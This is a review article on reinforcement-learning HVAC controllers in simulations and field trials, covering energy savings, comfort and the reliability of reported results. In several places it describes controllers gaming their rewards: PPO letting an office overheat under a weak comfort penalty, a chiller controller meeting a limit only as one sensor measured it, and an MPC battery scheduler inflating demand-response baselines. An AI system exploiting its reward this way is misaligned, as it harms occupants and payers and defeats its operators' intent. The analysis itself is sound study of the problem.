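*Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings* (Savino, Razzano and colleagues, 2025) also used Guideline 36 as its baseline. The study simulated four classrooms and a corridor at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, and trained SAC to set the fan speed, the dampers and the heating or cooling valve every 15 minutes. One version of the controller received the temperature of each zone, and the other received only the total number of degrees by which the zones were too warm or too cold.

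In January and February, the baseline used 30,149 kWh of electricity. The version with separate zone temperatures used 25,348 kWh, a saving of 16%, and the version with totals saved 14%. Both saved about 17% in summer.

The learned controllers also avoided the baseline's highest carbon dioxide levels. Under Guideline 36, carbon dioxide sometimes exceeded 1,600 parts per million early in the day, probably because the baseline's fixed schedule started the ventilation too late. Savino and colleagues report fewer temperature violations in their summary, but their summer results show a slight increase, mainly in secondary spaces such as the corridor.

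Savino and colleagues also blocked a shortcut before training by counting the electricity used by each zone's electric heater in the winter reward. These heaters worked alongside the building's central heat pump. If the reward had counted only the central equipment, the controller could have scored well by heating less there and letting the electric heaters make up the difference. The trained controllers instead shifted heating to the heat pump, which used 28 to 40% more electricity, while the electric heaters used 24% less.

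Savino and colleagues trained the controllers on a building that was occupied all day, then tested them in summer with classes only from 14:00 to 19:00. The version with totals started cooling long before anyone arrived, for 74 hours over the season. It used 10% more electricity than Guideline 36 and left the zones outside their temperature band more often. This was a failure in unfamiliar conditions, since breaking the limit improved neither energy use nor comfort. The version with separate zone temperatures did much better, using 19% less electricity than the baseline with only slightly more overheating.

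Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, also found cases in which learned controllers improved on the baseline. They trained the controllers entirely on stored operating data and tested them in simulated buildings. Across many tests, the share of time with temperature violations fell by at most 28.5% and power use by at most 12.1%, so a typical controller did less well.

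### Cycling and wear

In the master's thesis *Energy Efficient Control of Data Center HVAC Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Six Dijkstra (2024) trained controllers for the chiller plant of a simulated data centre. Some early controllers switched their commands back and forth at high frequency, which would wear out real valves and motors. The oscillations also caused peaks in power use, which worked against the aim of saving energy. Poor learning explains them better than a shortcut does. The thesis also considers several penalties for changing a command too much from one step to the next.

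In winter, Savino and colleagues' controllers ran the heat pump for 820 to 860 hours, compared with 440 under Guideline 36. The researchers say the controllers switched to longer, gentler heating that relies less on the electric heaters. The reward may also have encouraged longer running, because its penalty squares the heat pump's energy use at each step. Using 2 kWh in one step adds 4 to the penalty before weighting, while splitting it evenly over two steps adds 2.

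Starting is hard on a compressor, and a machine that runs steadily starts less often, so more running hours do not necessarily mean more wear. The study reports running hours but not the number of starts, so it cannot show whether the heat pump would have lasted longer or failed sooner. Ahmed and colleagues tried to prevent rapid compressor cycling by penalizing each start, but their formula had the loophole described earlier.

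### Humidity and hot water

A controller could save energy by leaving a room humid, but this shortcut is only a prediction. Cooling air below a certain temperature removes moisture but takes extra energy. A controller could instead supply more air at a milder temperature, which could keep the room below its temperature limit but leave it muggy. The Tokyo simulation calculates humidity and the energy needed to remove moisture, but its comfort limits cover only temperature and carbon dioxide. Manjavacas and colleagues gave their controllers humidity readings, but their reward did not penalise damp air either.

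*Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, multiplies in lukewarm water, so operators usually store hot tap water at about 60 °C, even though a cooler tank would save energy. In Li and Zhang's simulation, the cheapest policy within the standard range of settings kept the water at 37 °C, close to the ideal temperature for the bacterium. This was harmless because the water circulated through a heating system and did not reach any taps. A controller for a hot-water tank would have the same reason to lower the temperature if its reward included energy use but not hygiene. None of these studies tested such a controller.

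### What simulation cannot show

Simulated controllers often receive information that a real building cannot provide. The fresh-air rule in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* takes the number of occupants from the simulation's timetable. If the timetable listed 20 people but 30 turned up, the rule would supply two-thirds of the air they need, and carbon dioxide would settle at about 1,290 parts per million instead of 1,000. The breach would not appear in the controller's log unless the room also had a carbon dioxide sensor.

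A simulator's errors can be as large as the breaches. After being fitted to two days of data from the Californian office, Google's simulator differed from the measured temperatures by an average of 0.56 °C over the next day. It made the outer rooms too cold and much of the interior too warm. TD3's breaches in the hot data centre occurred in a different simulator and were at most 0.7 °C, but an error of half a degree would be enough to create or hide many breaches of that size.

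Weak baselines make the savings look better than they are. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* compares learned controllers with a simple rule that raises or lowers a setpoint once a room is more than half a degree outside its band. The rule uses the same measurements as the learned controllers, so the comparison is a fair test of what learning adds, but it is less useful to an owner who could install something better. Savino and colleagues cite simulations in which Guideline 36 saved 31% of heating and cooling energy compared with conventional rules in medium-sized commercial buildings. A learned controller that saved 20% compared with the same rules in those buildings would use about 16% more energy than Guideline 36. They also cite an earlier study in which learned supervisory control had no clear advantage over the guideline.

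A poor baseline can also make violations look better. In Turin, the learned controllers beat the guideline on air quality partly because the guideline started the fans too late in the morning. An engineer could probably have removed much of that advantage by starting them earlier.

Researchers can also tune a controller to the case they test it on. Savino and colleagues adjusted the reward weights by trial and error until the controllers saved about 17% with acceptable temperatures and air quality. The saving was therefore partly a target, which the final results were likely to reach. They also trained the controllers on January and July and tested them on periods that included those months. Their tests with new timetables are more informative, although the weather was the same.

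It is harder to tell how much a result depends on luck in training. Six Dijkstra used separate years of data for training, tuning and testing, and trained each of the three final designs ten times from different random starting points. Some of the controllers beat the baseline, but the results varied so much with the starting point that Six Dijkstra calls the learning unpredictable. Manjavacas and colleagues used a single random seed in all their experiments. They ran each trained controller for 20 simulated years and got nearly identical results every time, but this shows only that each controller was consistent once trained. Another training run could have produced a TD3 controller that broke the temperature limit much more or much less often.

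## What happened when these controllers ran real buildings?

In the main field trials, the learned controllers saved energy and mostly stayed within their limits. When rooms got too warm or too cold, the cause was more likely poor learning than the controller exploiting its reward.

Trials in real buildings avoid the errors of a simulator, but a building can run only one controller at a time, so researchers have to compare controllers on days with different weather and different numbers of people inside. Such trials are also rare. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found 2,892 papers on these two methods in heating and cooling, and only 4% of them focused on field tests.

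### Two chiller plants on alternate days

Luo and colleagues tested their chiller controller at two sites. They had adapted it from one that Google was using in its own data centres by 2018. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's conventional rules alternated daily for three months. Compared with the conventional rules, the learned controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

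The controllers alternated daily, and because a week has an odd number of days, each one eventually ran on every day of the week. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

The obvious unsafe shortcut for a chiller plant is to save energy by cooling less. This is unlikely to explain the savings, because the team compared hours with similar loads. Plants usually measure load by the heat the chilled water carries away, so the team would have compared an hour of reduced cooling with other low-load hours.

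Luo and colleagues also found savings that did not depend on cooling less. Their controller often ran the cooling towers harder than the conventional rules did. The towers used more power, but they sent colder water to the chillers, which then used less. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days, the machines run close to full capacity, so any controller has fewer choices.

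The conventional rules were a fairly strong baseline, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites for the trial. Luo and colleagues therefore expect larger savings at an average plant. Their controller also improved during the trial, though they fixed software faults in that time and the autumn weather may have helped.

Luo and colleagues published how often each controller kept measurements within their limits at one of the sites. The learned controller did so most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules. They conclude that the occupants were as comfortable as before. This conclusion is reasonable but indirect, since the controller ran the plant and not the rooms.

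The trials provide less evidence about wear, because the team kept the riskiest decisions away from the learned model. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so before stopping one, a controller needs to know whether the others can handle the load for the next two hours. Because the neural networks looked only 15 minutes ahead, Luo and colleagues wrote rules to set the number of running chillers and left the faster decisions to the learned model. They also left out the order in which the chillers take turns, which managers balance over several weeks.

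### Limits nobody had written down

The facility managers could tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the managers to write down 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements. One temperature limit was a formula containing six other quantities, some measured and others chosen by the manager.

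The team considered penalizing broken limits, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. This is one reason the controller discards commands that it predicts will break a limit, instead of weighing the breach against energy use.

The first list of limits contained mistakes. Some limits contradicted each other, so at times no command satisfied all of them and the plant went back to its conventional rules. Others were too strict, and the team discovered several of these when the conventional rules did something sensible that the learned controller was not allowed to do. A few were so tight that both controllers broke them, so the number of violations was not a reliable measure of harm.

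Limits that are too strict are fairly easy to find because they waste energy or leave the controller with nothing to do. A missing limit is harder to find because the controller runs smoothly, and may even save more energy, until someone notices the damage. Comparing the two controllers' decisions, as the trial did, could reveal some missing limits, but only if an engineer recognised the learned controller's choice as dangerous.

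A correctly written limit can still fail if the measurement behind it is wrong. Luo and colleagues found some sensors stuck on one value and others that used different units from the limits. For example, if a chilled water limit is 45 degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, the water will never appear too warm.

The learned controller also adapted to a sensor error. The chilled water had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a sensor in the main supply pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher, so setting that chiller to 45 °F brought the main sensor to 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F and saved energy.

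Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was right. If that sensor had been reading too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm without a violation appearing in the log. The controller had learned to satisfy the limit as measured and had no independent way to check which sensor was correct.

In an early version of the model, the neural networks often learned to predict energy use from the weather and the state of the plant, without using the commands. The conventional rules had given nearly the same commands day after day, so the historical data contained little evidence of what other commands would do. The networks' predictions looked accurate on that data but were useless for choosing between commands.

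The team detected this with tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, a model should predict that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. To make the networks respond to the commands, the team limited the inputs for each group of predictions to the commands that directly affected it and a limited set of relevant measurements. The model still missed some effects, such as the energy used by extra pumps. The team therefore trained it only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the conventional rules.

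### A test office on a hot day

The clearest failure in these trials happened in FLEXLAB, a facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes the test of a learned controller there, in a 60 m² office with six desks. Heated mannequins stood in for the workers, and the researchers released carbon dioxide to imitate their breathing.

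The learned controller ran for 9 days between August and October 2023, and a rule-based controller ran for 22. Every 15 minutes during working hours, the learned controller set the outdoor air damper to 20% or 100% open and the chilled water to 6.7 or 10 °C. Warmer water lets the chiller run more efficiently but removes less heat from the air.

On days when the outdoor temperature averaged below 24 °C, the learned controller used 16.8% less energy after correcting for weather. It opened the damper fully for much of the day, cooled the room with outdoor air and kept the chilled water at 10 °C. The extra fresh air also lowered the carbon dioxide level.

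Part of this saving reflects a weak baseline. The rule-based controller held the damper at 20% throughout the working day, even when the outside air was cool enough to help cool the building. Many ordinary control systems open the damper wider in such weather, and doing so would probably have achieved some of the 16.8% saving.

Only three of the test days were hotter, and the learned controller ran on two of them. On one of those two days, it started the morning by cooling the room with outdoor air and 10 °C water. As the day warmed up, it closed the damper to its minimum but kept the water at 10 °C, which was no longer cold enough, and the room temperature rose above its setpoint. After an hour, a separate safety algorithm overrode the controller and lowered the water temperature.

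Guo and colleagues describe this as a failure of the control, and the reward formula supports that description. In each 15-minute step, the controller lost 1 point for every kilowatt-hour used and 2.5 points for every degree the room was outside the range of 21 to 22.5 °C. The system usually used no more than 0.25 kWh in a step, so a room only 0.1 °C too warm lowered the reward as much as all the energy normally used in that step. Leaving the water warm therefore lowered the controller's reward, which means the controller was not exploiting the reward formula.

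Guo and colleagues are not certain what went wrong, but they suggest several possible causes. The controller had trained on only four selected days of weather, which may have included too few hot hours. Training was also unstable, and repeated runs sometimes gave different results. With only two water temperatures and two damper positions, the controller may not have learned how the room responds between those settings.

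Their other suggestion is a vicious circle that the simulator rarely or never produced. When the room is too warm, the air returning from it is warmer too, so the cooling coil has more heat to remove. If the chilled water is not cold enough, the supply air comes out too warm and the room heats up further. A controller trained without this situation could not have learned to switch to colder water early.

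It is also possible that the policy exploited an error in the simulator. If the simulated room stayed cool with 10 °C water on hot days, keeping the water at that temperature would have been the right choice in training. The trial did not test this. The simulator's room temperatures were typically off by 0.54 °C, and the comfort band extended only 0.5 °C above the setpoint, so the simulator could easily have been wrong about whether the room would stay within the band.

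Simulator errors do not always cause trouble. BERL's *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* describes a test in which researchers at a building-energy laboratory at Columbia University trained controllers on four models of the same test house. The models' rates of heat loss differed from one another by roughly 30%, but in the real house all four controllers kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint.

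A controller that measures the room temperature at every step can correct for a house that leaks more heat than expected. FLEXLAB's controller also measured the temperature but responded wrongly to it. Training in a slightly inaccurate simulator may therefore be less dangerous than training that leaves out the hardest conditions.

### An occupied house in Indiana

The most useful comparison of energy and comfort comes from an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The 208 m² house dates from the 1920s and is all-electric, with a heat pump and a backup heater. Researchers tested model predictive control there in February and March 2023 and a learned controller in January and February 2025, for about a month each. Both controllers adjusted the thermostat once an hour. The occupants had asked for 20 °C during the day and 18 °C at night.

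At the same outdoor temperatures, the learned controller used about 22% less energy per day than a thermostat held at 21 °C, and model predictive control (MPC) used about 20% less. A second calculation from the same trials put the savings at 20.9% for the learned controller (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and 18.1% for MPC (4.4 to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to tell which of the two saved more.

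These figures include savings from keeping the house cooler. The schedule of 20 and 18 °C averages about 19.5 °C, 1.5 degrees below the baseline. When it is 0 °C outside, that difference alone cuts the house's heat loss by about 7%, which an ordinary thermostat with a timer could also have achieved.

The researchers therefore compared the controllers' electricity use again, this time on days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. The controller that had used less electricity in the first comparison used more in this one.

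| | Thermostat at 21 °C | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved at the same outdoor temperature | baseline | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved at the same indoor–outdoor difference | baseline | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Average PPD, from return air temperature | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14% |

On these estimates, adjusting for indoor temperature removes about two-thirds of the learned controller's apparent saving and a little over a third of MPC's. These fractions are approximate because the two comparisons cover different ranges of weather. The learned controller's adjusted saving is also uncertain, with an interval from about −1% to 15%.

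PPD, the estimated share of people who would be uncomfortable, depends on where the temperature is measured. The 14% figure comes from a sensor in the duct that carries air back from the rooms, which better reflects the temperature of the whole house. At the thermostat, the learned controller's average PPD was 10%, which practitioners usually accept. The heat pump responded to the thermostat and often stopped when the air there was warm enough, even if the rest of the house was not.

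The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the month the learned controller ran. The first complaint came on the second day, while the controller was still adjusting and choosing low temperatures. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when both the setpoint and the measured temperature were 18 °C. The occupants had asked for 18 °C at that time of day, so the controller had not broken its limit, but the limit itself may have been too low.

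On a cold day, however, the controller held the house at 19 °C in the daytime instead of the 20 °C the occupants wanted. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off set by the reward's weight on comfort, but that weight was already high. The penalty was $3 for each degree-hour away from the target, compared with $0.15 for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. According to the researchers' models of the house, keeping it one degree warmer would have cost less than 30 cents an hour, even with the backup heater. The reward also included a peak-demand charge, but it was too small to make a colder house worthwhile.

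A more likely cause is that the controller planned with a simpler formula instead of maximising this reward directly. The formula squared the difference from the target temperature, and the controller used the reward to adjust the formula's weights over time. Squaring makes the penalty for small departures from the target very small, as in the worked example of the heated house. If so, the cold afternoons came from incomplete learning, and the controller would have earned more reward by keeping the house warmer. The occupants had not agreed to the lower temperature, so it was not an accepted trade-off either.

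As a safeguard, MPC tested different comfort weights in its model of the house every 12 hours and picked the lowest one that kept the predicted average PPD below 10%. The researchers then adjusted that weight using hand-tuned factors for day and night. The learned controller's weight stayed fixed because its design did not allow such a check.

The learned controller took less work to set up, though some of the work it avoided had kept the occupants comfortable. The researchers estimate that fitting and tuning it for another house would take about two days, compared with five for MPC. Sensors would add about four days in either case.

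Learning in an occupied house also caused problems. The controller updated its model of the house from daily experience, and at one stage the model implied that sunshine cooled the rooms. Faults in outside services and measuring equipment interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in all. If a command fails to reach the thermostat but is logged as carried out, the controller learns from an action that never happened. The researchers recommend checking that the thermostat setting has changed before using the data.

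### Less air in Meta's data centres

Since 2021, Meta has used reinforcement learning to set how much air the fans supply in some of its data centres. A water mist cools or humidifies outdoor air if necessary, and the fans then push it past the servers. In one pilot region, the learned controller cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, averaged over several years and different kinds of weather.

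The 20% saving applies only to the supply fans, not to cooling as a whole, and it may reflect a fairly small change in airflow. In an ideal system, fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so about 7% less air saves 20% of the fan energy.

In Meta's data centres, the unsafe shortcut would be to supply too little air and let the servers overheat. Meta was concerned that a policy learning on live equipment could break service requirements or cause dangerous temperatures, so it trained the policy in a physics-based simulator. Each simulated run started from conditions recorded in the data centres, and the simulator added conditions that had not yet occurred. Meta wanted to save energy and water while limiting the temperature rise on the servers' air-intake side.

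Meta reports that temperatures never went outside its specification during the pilot. Its data centres operate between 18 and 30 °C, so even TD3's worst breach in the simulated data centre, 27.7 °C, would have been within that range.

The evidence from Meta is weaker than the evidence from the chiller plants. It comes from Meta's own engineering blog, which compares the learned airflow with the old setpoint but does not explain in detail how the company calculated the average savings. Still, Meta was confident enough in the method to start extending it to its other existing data centres.

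### How reliable are the reported savings?

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 field papers describing 206 tests. Most concern model predictive control (MPC). Their tables list 16 papers that tested reinforcement learning, two of them alongside MPC. The longest of these trials ran for a year in a three-storey building in Nashville and cut energy use by 13 to 14%. Another ran for 49 days in an office in Dübendorf, Switzerland, and reduced temperature violations by 68% with similar energy use, although the baseline was simulated.

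The review concluded that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. One common problem was a simulated baseline, in which researchers measured the new controller's energy use in the real building but used a computer model to estimate the old controller's. Such models can easily be wrong by 10 to 20%, which is about as much as an advanced controller typically saves. Researchers also adjust some of the models' settings by hand, and Khabbazi and colleagues warn that the pressure to publish impressive results could influence those choices without anyone intending it.

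Testing only part of a building can also exaggerate the savings. If a controller lets one office cool down, heat flows in through the walls from the offices next door, and their heating uses more energy to replace it. A test of the first office alone doesn't measure that extra use. Tests of part of a commercial building reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for tests of whole buildings.

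Short tests can also overstate savings, because walls and floors store heat. A controller that lets the rooms cool down can draw on that heat for several days, and the old controller has to replace it after the test ends. In homes, reported cost savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

Luo and colleagues alternated controllers every day, and such short turns could cause the same error. If the learned controller had left the buildings warm, the conventional rules would have faced a higher cooling load the next day. Comparing the controllers at equal cooling load, as the team did, should remove much of this error, because those hours would have been compared with other high-load hours.

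Khabbazi and colleagues had 53 tests left after excluding those with these problems. The average energy saving, weighted by test length, was 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. Individual results ranged from a slight increase in energy use to a 60% saving. The savings are therefore probably real in many buildings, but one short trial is poor evidence of what another owner should expect.

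The three exclusions did not address comfort, so a test could last for months, cover a whole building and use a measured baseline, yet still credit a controller with savings that came from colder rooms. In the Indiana house, correcting for this changed which controller looked better. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings, so it is often impossible to tell whether a difference between two controllers is larger than chance alone would produce.

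### Accidents and unpublished failures

Published trials are a poor guide to how often learned controllers cause serious accidents. Khabbazi and colleagues covered only peer-reviewed papers and examined savings and costs, not accidents. All 104 papers reported some benefit. Researchers whose controller damaged a compressor in its first week may have had no savings to publish, and a company that withdraws a controller has little reason to announce it.

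There are also too few trials to rule out fairly common accidents. Suppose that none of the 16 papers on reinforcement learning involved a serious accident, and that each counts as one independent trial. Even if such accidents happened in one trial out of six, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 16.

The buildings in these trials also had unusual protection. In the chiller trials, the plant switched back to its conventional rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set amount, and either DeepMind's team or the operator of the building management system could switch the controller off by hand. In FLEXLAB, the safety algorithm intervened after an hour. An owner who installed the same controller without engineers and backup systems monitoring it could see worse results.

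Published papers can also leave out failures. Guo and colleagues reported their results from hot days separately and called them a failure. If they had excluded those days as outliers, readers would have seen the 16.8% saving but not the failure.

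## What can go wrong when controllers cut demand for the grid?

Demand response gives a controller new ways to score well while breaking a limit. In simulation, learned controllers have saved money by letting rooms get too warm. Companies have inflated the payments they receive by raising the baseline that the grid operator uses to measure their cuts in demand, and a conventional planning controller did the same in simulation.

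### How the payment works

In the simplest schemes, electricity costs more at busy times, and customers save by using it at other hours. Other schemes pay customers to use less. The utility or grid operator calls an *event*, usually a few hours long, and pays for the difference between a *baseline* and the customer's actual use. *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (Muthirayan and Khargonekar, 2023) defines the baseline as an estimate of what the customer would have used without the event. Nobody can measure that directly, so the operator estimates it from other days.

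Ellman and Xiao (2019), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines*, give the basic formula:

payment = rate × (baseline − actual use)

The baseline is usually the customer's average use during the same hours on recent days without events. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) describes a variant called HighXofY, which averages only the X days with the highest use out of the last Y days.

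### One hot evening

Suppose an air-conditioned home normally uses 8 kWh between 5 and 9 pm, and its baseline is also 8 kWh. Electricity costs 20 cents per kWh, and the programme pays 50 cents for each kWh below the baseline. During an event, avoiding 1 kWh is therefore worth 70 cents instead of 20. The table shows three things a controller could do. Its figures exclude the electricity needed to cool the house again after 9 pm.

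| Controller's choice | Extra use before 5 pm | Use from 5 to 9 pm | Payment | Saved on the bill | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let rooms warm to the top of the comfort band | 0 | 6 kWh | $1.00 | $0.40 | $1.40 |
| Cool the house beforehand | 3 kWh | 4 kWh | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.20 |
| Switch the air conditioner off | 0 | 1 kWh | $3.50 | $1.40 | $4.90 |

Cooling the house before the event, or *pre-cooling*, is a normal part of demand response. The walls and floors stay cool for hours, so the air conditioner has less to do during the event. Pre-cooling becomes an unsafe shortcut if the house is uncomfortably cold at 4 pm and the reward penalises that too little. Ellman and Xiao also mention a type of programme whose baseline is the load at the start of the event. In that type of programme, running the air conditioner hard just before 5 pm would also raise the baseline.

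Switching the air conditioner off earns the most during an event. If the rooms are on average 2 degrees too warm for the four hours, the discomfort is 8 K h. The controller gains $3.50 compared with staying inside the comfort band, so a penalty below about 44 cents per K h is too small to prevent this. On an ordinary evening, the same 5 kWh is worth only $1.00, so 13 cents per K h is enough. A penalty of 25 cents per K h would therefore work in tests on ordinary days but fail during an event.

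Fines for failing to deliver a promised reduction can have a similar effect. In October 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved tougher penalties of this kind for the market run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*. If a company adds such fines to a controller's reward, it may also need to raise the penalty for discomfort.

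### Comfort and cost in learned demand response

Learned controllers have taken the shortcut of letting occupants get uncomfortable in a simulated office. For *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Building Demand Response* (2024), Sanchez and Cai trained controllers to choose the office's temperature setpoint every 15 minutes. Electricity cost 22.2 cents per kWh from noon to 6 pm and 7.7 cents at other times. The comfort band was 21.5 to 23.5 °C during working hours. This scheme had no baseline, so the controllers could save money only by using less electricity or shifting use to cheaper times.

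The standard controllers, trained with the PPO algorithm, had a comfort penalty in their reward. The constrained controllers were trained to maximise cost savings subject to a limit on expected total discomfort. Sanchez and Cai (2025) repeated the comparison in *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, training the constrained controllers from ten random starting points. They also tried a simpler linear policy in place of a neural network. The table gives savings relative to a controller that minimised energy use at each step and stayed within the band.

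| Controller | Saving, 2024 | Discomfort, 2024 | Saving, 2025 | Discomfort, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 20% | 0 | 22.5% | 0 |
| PPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 36.3% | 113 K h | 26.2% | 39 K h |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 8.1% | 4 K h | 9.0% | 1.4 K h |
| Constrained, neural network | 22.7% | 3 K h | 12.3% | 1.1 K h |
| Constrained, linear | not tested | not tested | 16.1% | 0.3 K h |

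With the lowest weight on discomfort, PPO found a true exploit of the reward. In the 2025 test, its 39 K h of discomfort lowered its score by the equivalent of at most about $1.60, while its electricity bill was $5.10 lower than with a weight of 1. Sanchez and Cai chose weights far apart, so their result shows what a bad weight does but not how often designers choose one. They also tried ten weights between 0.1 and 1, and those up to 0.4 saved more than the constrained neural network but caused at least 7.5 K h of discomfort.

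The constrained neural network saved an average of 12.3% in the second study, much less than in the first. Its training runs varied widely, with one of the best saving 20% and one of the worst 11%. The 2024 figure may therefore have come from a lucky run, although the difference may also be due to the later study training on one-day episodes instead of two-day ones. Model predictive control did best in 2025 among the controllers that kept discomfort low, but it had an exact model of the simulated office, which is impossible to get for a real building.

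The linear controller saved money but used 240 kWh, 30% more than the energy-minimising controller and 25% more than model predictive control. Its bill was lower because it used a larger share of its electricity when prices were low. An owner who only wants a lower bill can accept this trade-off, but one who also wants lower emissions would need to include energy or carbon in the reward. Sanchez and Cai cite an early learned controller for cooling storage with the same problem. It cut costs by 8.1% or 13.9%, depending on the tariff, but raised energy use by 3.5% or 6.2%.

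Another approach is to learn from occupants what is comfortable. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) simulates an air conditioner that responds to wholesale prices and learns from occupants' overrides. It reports large cost savings, with comfort equal to or better than the baselines. But people who are asleep, or who have given up adjusting the thermostat, don't override it. A controller that treats a lack of overrides as a sign of comfort could save money by leaving these people uncomfortable.

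There is little field evidence on learned demand response. Sanchez and Cai cite a trial in a real house that showed potential cost savings of 10 to 20%, but they give no comfort figure. More is known about model predictive control. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes four Californian projects covering a house, six small commercial sites, a large office and a university campus. The controllers cut the electrical load they managed by 30 to 80% during six-hour periods of high prices, and the researchers report that comfort stayed the same or improved.

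Those projects show that large reductions need not make people uncomfortable, but not all of the savings came from shifting demand. In the large office, where energy and costs fell by 50 to 60% in summer, the controller saved much of the energy by reducing simultaneous heating and cooling. The prices were also fictitious, based on conditions on the Californian grid.

### Raising the baseline

In a programme with a baseline, a controller can earn more by using extra electricity on days without events. Suppose the home's baseline is its average use over ten ordinary evenings, and the controller uses an extra 1 kWh each evening. The extra electricity costs $2.00 and raises the payment for each event by 50 cents, so the controller comes out ahead only if more than four events use that baseline. If the programme averages only the highest five of the ten evenings, the controller needs to raise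 use on only those five, and it breaks even after two events.

A battery makes raising the baseline far cheaper. It can charge during the evening and power the house later that night, so the household loses only the energy wasted in the battery. If 10% is lost, raising the baseline by 1 kWh costs about 20 cents over ten evenings, and the household earns more than that from a single event.

Ellman and Xiao simulated a Honolulu home with solar panels and 27 kWh of batteries in a programme with up to 104 demand-response events a year. Model predictive control scheduled the batteries to minimise the household's net cost. Without the programme, the home drew only about 0.1 kW from the grid between 5 and 9 pm, because the batteries covered most of its needs.

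The programme paid $2 a month for each kilowatt of average reduction, measured against a baseline. The controller raised that baseline to 1.1 kW and exported 0.4 kW during events, so the utility would have paid for a reduction of 1.5 kW when the home had cut its evening demand by only 0.5 kW. At $10 per kilowatt, the controller raised the baseline to 4.8 kW, and 73% of the apparent reduction came from the inflated baseline.

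The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how the batteries would have run without the programme, and several schedules would have been equally cheap. Ellman and Xiao used one that kept evening purchases as low as possible, because it is simple and realistic for batteries already in homes. If they had used a schedule with higher evening use, less of the reduction would have counted as inflation.

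This was a fault in the programme's payment rule, since the controller did what the household would have wanted financially. The utility and its other customers bore the cost. Ellman and Xiao warn that households could inflate their baselines this way without knowing it, because the software does it for them and nobody has to sit in an overcooled house.

A learned controller could find the same shortcut if it had enough information about the baseline and its training gave enough weight to payments several days ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15-minute steps, a payment a week away counts for only about 0.1% as much as an immediate one. Sanchez and Cai's controllers could not have found the shortcut because their reward had no baseline, so their results don't show whether learned controllers would manipulate one.

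The real cases on record involve decisions by companies. The Lincoln paper mill cut its own power generation by about 3 MW during the five days that set its baseline and spent $10,000 on replacement electricity, which made its normal demand look higher (FERC, 2020). FERC's enforcement staff concluded that a scheme at the Rumford paper mill cost New England consumers about $3.3 million for demand response that never occurred (FERC, 2013).

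A more recent case involved Linde, an industrial gas company, and NIPSCO, the utility that submitted its offers to MISO. MISO paid the wholesale price for the difference between baseline and actual use, according to FERC's consent agreement with the two companies. Utility Dive reported that FERC's enforcement office contended Linde had kept its baseline artificially high for five years from August 2017. RTO Insider's *FERC Orders $66.7M in Penalties and Disgorgement on Linde and NIPSCO* reported that the companies had to pay a combined $66.7 million in penalties and returned profits.

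MISO has since tightened its rules, partly to stop baseline gaming, and the changes took effect on 19 July 2025 (Energy Bar Association, 2025). Researchers have also proposed programmes that make inflating baselines less profitable. In one design that Ellman and Xiao describe, customers report their own baselines. The operator leaves some customers out of each event and penalises those customers if their use differs from what they reported.

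Muthirayan and Khargonekar instead vary the payment rate slightly and use customers' responses to estimate the baseline. They prove that the extra cost of not knowing the baseline grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of days. This result describes long-run growth, so an operator cannot use it to work out how much a programme would lose in its first year.

### Many homes recovering at once

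Demand response can also move a peak instead of removing it. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 3 kW air conditioner that normally runs a third of the time. The air conditioners run at different times, so together they draw about 1,000 kW. An event switches them all off from 5 to 9 pm, and by the end every house is too warm. At 9 pm they all start together and draw 3,000 kW, three times the normal load. This is a *rebound peak*, and it could overload local equipment even if the event went well.

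A controller rewarded only for one home's bill and comfort has no incentive to prevent a surge in demand when many homes start cooling at once. Its measurements usually leave out the neighbours' demand. Starting at full power cools the house soonest and costs the same whether or not everyone else does it. Varying prices can also cause a surge if thousands of controllers delay demand until the same cheap hour.

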